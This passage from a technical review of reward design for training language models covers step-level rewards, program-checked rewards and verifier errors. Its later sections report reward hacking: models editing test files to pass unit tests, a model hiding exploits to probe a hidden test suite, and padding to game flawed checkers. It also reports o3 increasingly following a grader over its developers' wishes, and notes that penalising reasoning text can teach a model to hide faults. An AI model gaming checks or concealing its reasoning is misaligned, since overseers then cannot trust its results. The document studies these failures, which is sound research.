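| "We need the number of groups" | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| "12 pens make 2 groups" | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| "Each group costs 4 dollars" | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "So the total is 8" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Under the sum, the planning step gets credit even though the solution goes wrong right after it, and the second false step gets credit because the last line scores well. When Cheng and colleagues trained with the sum, the policy learned to plan without ever solving the problem, and training collapsed at the start. PURE does not reward padding, but it can favor shorter responses, since an extra step can lower the minimum step reward but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues also observed responses with one step or none, and Gadetsky and colleagues later saw the same failures when they used PURE.

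Rahman and colleagues tried a gentler rule called selective advantage. A step keeps a positive advantage only if the judge marks it correct, and a negative one only if the judge marks it incorrect. All other advantages become 0. In the GRPO example with an answer matcher, this rule would lower the advantage of "12 pens make 2 groups" from +1.73 to 0, so training would no longer reinforce the error but wouldn't discourage it either. The rule also led to padding until the researchers added a penalty on the number of steps.

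Rules that penalise the text of a model's reasoning can also teach the model to hide a fault rather than correct it.

### Keeping the answer check in charge

Other methods use a program to check the answer and apply the learned scores only where they can do less harm. The simplest multiplies the two rewards, so a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 even if its reasoning scores well. Tan and colleagues found that this prevented the collapse but barely improved accuracy, which peaked at 46.7% on OlympiadBench, compared with 46.3% for the answer check alone.

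Their own method, PAPO, computes two advantages and adds them:

1. It normalises the answer rewards across the whole group, as GRPO does.
2. It normalises the reasoning grades across the correct responses only. Wrong responses get 0 from this part.
3. It adds the two numbers for each response.

Suppose a group contains two As, two Cs and four Bs, and the judge gives A a grade of 1 and C a grade of 0.5. Multiplying the rewards and then normalising gives each A +1.51, each C +0.30 and each B −0.90, so training still reinforces C. PAPO gives each A +2, each C 0 and each B −1.

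Tan and colleagues also argue that PAPO helps because the policy keeps learning from groups in which every answer is correct. The policy also keeps learning from these groups if the two rewards are multiplied, because the product is then just the reasoning grade, which both methods normalise in the same way. PAPO's advantage over multiplication must therefore come from groups with both right and wrong answers.

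*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores in the opposite case, when every sampled answer is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are wrong, it gives each step the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, then normalises these sums across every step in the group. All-wrong groups were common for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, occurring on 45.6% of MATH prompts before training and still on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO.

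VeriGate's drawback is that it relies on the reward model where that model is least accurate. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores of Qwen's process reward model matched correctness reasonably well on MATH but much less well on harder problems. They prove that adding the same amount to all the summed scores for a prompt, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, leaves the advantages unchanged. This doesn't rule out padding, because extra steps raise the sums of long solutions more than those of short ones. The gate itself probably protects better against padding, since the answer check replaces the reward model's scores as soon as one sample is correct.

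PRIME addresses a different weakness, that a fixed reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. Its step scores are implicit rewards learned from outcome labels alone, as in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, PRIME samples a group of responses, labels each one by checking its answer, and uses those labels to update the reward model on the same batch. It then combines the step scores with the answer reward and compares each response with the others in its group.

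If the policy finds a way to raise its score with wrong answers, the next labels will penalize it, but they won't penalize C, because C's answers are right. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* also reports that adding step labels from Math-Shepherd did not improve results further. This is consistent with outcomes already containing much of the same information, though Math-Shepherd's labels are themselves derived from final answers.

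### Comparisons with the answer check alone

A fair test changes only the reward and keeps the policy, problems and training settings the same. Several of these methods have been tested in nearly this way. The table gives average accuracy across three benchmarks for uPRM and six for the others.

| Method | Policy | Answer check alone | With the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| uPRM, step scores only | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% |
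| uPRM, step scores only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| VeriGate | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.8% | 27.8% |
| VeriGate | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0% | 43.6% |
| PAPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 44.8% |
| PAPO | Qwen2.5-14B | 47.1% | 52.4% |
| ScalePRM, verdict only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.9% | 47.4% |

The uPRM comparison is the cleanest test of step scores because Gadetsky and colleagues changed only the source of the reward and ran each setting three times. However, the settings came from PURE and may suit step scores better. On the smaller policy, the gain of about 4 points is well beyond the variation between runs. uPRM averages only 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for an earlier 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K's human labels, so it is another example of a less accurate reward model that works well for training.

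PURE's results are less settled, because they seem to depend heavily on the reward model. Cheng and colleagues report that PURE performed as well as training with answer checks in 30% as many steps. Their best model also used answer checks on 10% of the problems and averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks. But when Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE with their own supervised reward model, adding the same share of answer checks didn't reliably delay the collapse, and in one case it came sooner.

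VeriGate's headline gains of 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. The absolute gains are 3.0 and 1.6 points. More than two thirds of the smaller policy's gain comes from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO, which uses only the answer check, reached 26.6%. The gate clearly matters, though. When Agrawal and colleagues removed it and trained on the step scores alone, the smaller policy's average fell to 21.7%, below that of ordinary GRPO.

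PAPO has the most thorough controls. Tan and colleagues used three random seeds and improved the average for all five policies they tested, including one from outside the Qwen family. Replacing the judge's grades with random ones made the policy worse than GRPO, and rewarding length among correct answers helped only briefly. The judge agreed with human graders on 94.6% of correct answers. But it had a reference solution, while the answer check used only the final answer, so part of PAPO's gain may come from that extra information.

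In ScalePRM's best-known result, the reward was the judge's final "Yes" or "No", so the result doesn't test step rewards. The judge checked every step before giving that verdict, which may be why the verdict beat the answer check as a reward. The lead was similar, 45.2% to 41.4%, when the researchers averaged 16 samples per problem, and random rewards brought no improvement. In a smaller comparison on three benchmarks, selective advantage reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38% for the answer check. This is some evidence that assigning credit to individual steps improves on using the verdict alone.

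Rahman and colleagues list PRIME at 43.6%, close to the 43.9% for their answer check. The two figures aren't comparable, because they took the first from PRIME's own paper, where the training was different.

None of these comparisons equalises the total compute. Each learned reward requires running another language model on at least some of the responses. PAPO's judge grades only the correct responses, and VeriGate scores steps only in groups where every answer is wrong. The extra model is often larger than the policy. uPRM's reward model, for example, has about nine times as many parameters as the smallest policy it trained. A developer with reliable answer checks could use the same compute for more samples or longer training instead. That might not close the gap, since GRPO's accuracy on OlympiadBench in the PAPO experiment peaked at step 750 and then fell from 46.3% to 43.0%.

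## Rewards checked by a program in mathematics and code

Most of the step-level rewards above competed with rewards from a program that checks the final answer. A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by applying a fixed rule to the output, and training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some papers also count training as RLVR when a language model compares the answer with a reference answer, but this case is borderline because the model can make the errors of a learned judge, such as accepting an empty response.

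### What a pass certifies

An answer matcher finds the final answer in a response, often inside a box that the prompt asks for, and checks whether it matches a reference answer under the program's rules for equivalence. It doesn't check whether the reference is right or the steps are sound, so solution C passes.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A pass doesn't show that the program works on other inputs, such as the 9 pens on which C's method failed when it was written as code. A pass also counts only if the tests that ran are the ones the developer wrote.

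A formal proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. It would reject C's first step, which amounts to "12 = 2 × 3". Of the three programs, only the proof checker verifies reasoning, and it verifies only the reasoning in the formal proof. A policy could repeat C's false step in its chain of thought and then have Lean verify 12 ÷ 3 × 2 = 8 by calculation.

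The checker also doesn't verify that the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone translates the pen problem as "some number equals 8", the proof is trivial and worthless. Lean lets an author fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry" and gives only a warning, so the reward program has to reject any proof that relies on "sorry". Proofs in ordinary prose still need a learned grader, like the one DeepSeek trained.

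### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, on the sum of two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. A program checked both. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

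*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using learned rewards on reasoning tasks: the policy may exploit them, and retraining the reward model takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. Its evidence of exploitation is one run in which the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming problems. That reward model was trained only on non-reasoning questions, so the run shows that a learned reward for helpfulness can damage reasoning as a side effect, but not what would happen if a reward model trained on mathematics scored mathematics.

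DeepSeek did use learned rewards to train the final model, R1, on general requests. It scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning, and used a separate model to score the whole response for safety. It used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking. DeepSeek also used DeepSeek-V3 to compare some answers with reference answers when choosing solutions for supervised fine-tuning.

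To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek also used a program to reward the share of words in the target language, regardless of whether the answer was correct. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance.

The results at each stage show roughly what each kind of training added:

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
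|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | program checks only | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | imitation of a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | program checks | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | imitation of 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | program checks and learned rewards | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Training with program-checked rewards turned Dev1 into Dev2, adding 15 points on AIME and little on the two chat benchmarks. The last stage added much more on the chat benchmarks and little on AIME, though it also brought a large gain on Codeforces. Part of the gain on Arena-Hard may come from the labels, since DeepSeek-V3 judged the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%) and on the science questions of GPQA (75.8% to 71.5%),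 so making the model readable and helpful may have reduced its reasoning ability somewhat.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the keys to this kind of training are hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade recipe, from December 2025, divides training similarly but in a different order. Wang and colleagues train with learned rewards first, then on instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. They report that the first stage improves reasoning too, partly by making responses less wordy. The later training with program checks could also undo any damage from the learned reward. Their 14-billion-parameter model gained 11.5 points on LiveCodeBench between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, but only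 2.2 on AIME 2025, where it started at 81.1%.

### Compared with learned rewards

The main weakness of program checks is that they only work on tasks with an answer key, tests or a formal statement, so they can't judge an essay. Even in mathematics, Aggarwal and colleagues found that training with rewards from a rule-based matcher worked far worse than with rewards from a large language model when the answers were matrices, sets or functions.

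Checking answers with a program doesn't require running a second large model, but some checks are slow. According to Wang and colleagues, checking a mathematical answer is orders of magnitude faster than checking code, which is one reason they train on the two subjects separately. Someone also has to write the tests and collect problems with known answers before training starts.

The feedback is sparse, usually one number per solution. Scoring code by the share of tests it passes gives finer feedback but creates a new shortcut. If four of ten tests expect the output "no", a program that always prints "no" scores 0.4.

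Program checks don't always produce the more accurate policy in head-to-head experiments. Several learned rewards beat the answer check in the previous section's comparisons, though most of those policies were small. However, the learned reward in an early Nemotron-Cascade run made the model slightly worse at mathematics.

Program checks seem to hold up better than a judge's grades in long training runs. Tan and colleagues trained one policy on a judge's grades alone, and it collapsed within 700 steps. The policy they trained on answer checks declined only slightly. R1-Zero was still improving after 8,000 steps, but it is nearly a hundred times larger than their policies, so its longer run is only suggestive.

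### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose an answer matcher rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, at random. If the policy is right with probability $a$, its expected reward is

$$0.8a+0.05(1-a)=0.05+0.75a$$

If a checking program accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones at fixed rates, a model can raise its average reward only by being right more often. Each extra point of accuracy adds 1 minus the sum of the two error rates to the reward. If the rates add up to 0.25, for example, each point of accuracy adds 0.75 points of reward instead of 1. Learning is slower but still goes in the right direction as long as the rates add up to less than 1.

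Individual updates can still be very noisy. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 4% of its responses are correct and accepted, and 4.75% are wrong but accepted, so more than half of the rewarded responses are wrong.

Now suppose the matcher has the same error rates, but it accepts wrong answers because a flaw in the program passes any final line that contains the correct number. Of the policy's wrong responses, 5% hedge, as in "the total is 8 or 24". A hedged response always passes, while a plain correct one still passes only 80% of the time. A policy that always hedges earns an average reward of 1, and a policy that always gives a plain correct answer earns 0.8. The error rates measured before training don't distinguish this matcher from the earlier one.

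Random and systematic errors in checking have had different effects in experiments. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which training tolerated random errors of up to 15%. It also cites Egashira and colleagues, who introduced systematic errors into arithmetic checks. The results ranged from slower learning to collapse, and the overall error rate didn't predict which would happen.

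In a third study they cite, Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that randomly rejecting right answers on GSM8K did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. Both errors affect the slope equally, but their effects differ once GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If a policy solves a problem 80% of the time, the average gap in weight between right and wrong answers is 2.5 with a perfect matcher. Rejecting 20% of right answers cuts the gap to 1.67, while accepting 20% of wrong ones cuts it only to 2.18. For a problem solved 20% of the time, the last two figures swap. The finding may therefore apply mainly to problems that the policy usually solves.

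Matchers make systematic errors. A rule-based matcher tends to reject correct answers written in an unfamiliar form, and a policy can learn to use the expected form, which is mostly harmless. Model-based matchers handle more forms but can accept responses that contain no answer, as the small general-verifier model did.

### Passing without solving the problem

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that program checks are less robust to reward hacking than people often assume, because rewarding only the answer encourages guessing and made-up reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, a policy that guesses earns half of the maximum reward on average, and GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. Program checks are still robust to persuasion, since a confident tone can't change whether two numbers match.

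Automated checks are more error-prone when the tests are incomplete. Arunkumar and colleagues cite Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The audit found that the tests for 28.5% of the tasks accept an incorrect patch.

A policy that can change files may be able to pass tests by editing them, even if the tests have no flaws. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two large open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where the only reward was for passing unit tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. They also describe an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a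 hidden test suite.

Running untouched copies of the tests somewhere the policy can't reach would prevent it from editing them, but the policy could still write code that works only on the inputs it has discovered.

### An exact checker made worse in seven ways

To measure how a flawed checker affects training, researchers need an exact standard to compare it with. Arunkumar and colleagues built one for the narrow task of explaining why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's authorisation level. There are 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The exact reward compares these sets with the features an explanation cites and deducts points for missing or irrelevant ones.

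They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps on this reward and on seven kinds of degraded versions of it, using the exact reward to track true quality. True quality was 0.731 before this training. Two results for the same setting come from two random seeds.

| Reward used in training | Flaw | True quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | one access rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
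| Language model judge | a model decides which features the text cites | 0.865 |
| Coarse features | related features count as one | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% noise | random errors about which features the text cites | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | as above | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | as above | 0.641 |
| Decision only | ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
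| Sufficiency | accepts any set of features that settles the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

With the recall and sufficiency rewards, the policy learned to cite unnecessary features, because citing nearly every feature satisfies both. Under the sufficiency reward, the number of cited features rose from between 5 and 6 to about 8. In one of those runs, the flawed reward ended at 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667.

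The decision-only reward failed for a different reason. Almost every response named the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps the model had no differences in reward to learn from. An answer matcher also gives every response the same reward when a group contains only As and Cs.

Outdated rules and coarse features did little harm because they mostly preserved the order of the explanations. Noise did more damage than you would expect from its rate, because a 15% error rate on each of ten features leaves about 80% of responses with at least one error.

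Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each reward's selection error, the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The error was 0.504 for the decision-only reward and 0.208 for sufficiency. An answer matcher comparing A with C would have a selection error of exactly 0.5. In the main experiment, the loss of quality was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of steps that gave any signal. When this product was the same, rewards that overrate explanations lowered quality 2.3 times as much as rewards that underrate them.

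The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and settings, the sufficiency reward always lowered quality compared with the exact one, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22. They didn't test mathematics or code, where they describe the checkers as exact, though an answer matcher is exact only about the answer.

### The dispute over what RLVR adds

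RLVR clearly makes a model more accurate on a single attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve new problems, or only makes it more likely to write solutions it could already find. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained with RLVR solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the original models overtook them when $k$ was large enough.

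Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt but reduce the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose the original model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45%, compared with 16% for the original. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. GRPO makes this outcome more likely because a group of eight samples from the original model contains no right answer to the second problem 85% of the time.

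One reply is that pass@k credits lucky answers like C's. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@K, which also requires a valid chain of thought, models trained with RLVR stayed ahead. They concluded that rewarding only final answers can still improve reasoning. However, Yue and colleagues had checked some of the original models' rare successes by hand and found valid reasoning among them. Another reply, in NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025), is that longer training on more varied tasks produces solutions to problems that the original model failed to solve in many attempts.

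Training can improve a model's score even when the reward carries no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. The paper attributes Qwen's gain to training that amplified useful behaviors the model already had, such as working through problems in code.

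Random rewards don't always improve results, even with Qwen models. Rahman and colleagues saw no improvement from them when they tested ScalePRM. But a gain on a Qwen model is weak evidence that a particular reward works unless the researchers also tried a random one.

### Checking the steps with a program

A program can check steps as well as answers if it has a reference solution. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* compares rewarding steps with rewarding answers on GSM8K, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B. The step reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. Accuracy on the test problems was 63.7% with the step reward alone and 53.8% with the answer reward alone.

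The reasoning itself did not improve in the same way. The paper's abstract claims more valid steps for the model trained on steps, but its own results on 45 questions point the other way:

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid chains of thought | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

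The model trained on steps wrote the longest chains, with repeated steps and contradictions. Adding a small reward for the answer seems to have fixed most of this with little loss of accuracy, though 45 questions are too few to be sure. A mixture with only 10% of the weight on steps reached 49.3%, worse than rewarding answers alone. The most plausible explanations are noise or a conflict between the two rewards.

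The gap of 10 points is too large to come from the choice of test questions. But the step reward had more information, because it used the full reference solution. The step reward can also misjudge correct solutions. If the reference for the pen problem has the values 4 and 8, and the program compares only numbers, C earns 2/3 for its steps of 2, 4 and 8. A correct solution that finds the price of one pen and multiplies by 12 earns only 1/2.

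### Learning to please the grader

A policy trained to pass a particular test might learn to seek reward more generally. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe during training, because a model that seeks reward and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

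To separate the two motives, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The difference in how often the two copies broke the promise measures how far the model favors what the grader rewards over what the leadership wants.

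They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty, a gap of 16 points. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points.

Similar tests with harmless choices of coding style showed the same overall trend. The late version more often followed the grader's preferences when they conflicted with those of users or developers, or even with a fictional EU law. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on some coding tasks but uncertain on others, and all of this evidence comes from a single training run.

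Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader's wishes earns more under almost any kind of reward, so the problem shouldn't be specific to learned scores, though they did not compare different kinds. Results from the models that Redwood Research trained on unit tests support this argument. On a choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Program checks therefore don't prevent reward-seeking, at least when a policy can earn the reward by editing the tests. Nobody has yet run the same test on matched models trained with learned rewards, so it is unknown which kind of reward encourages reward-seeking more. Coding tasks may be especially prone to it, because the policy can often see from the tests exactly what the grader will check.
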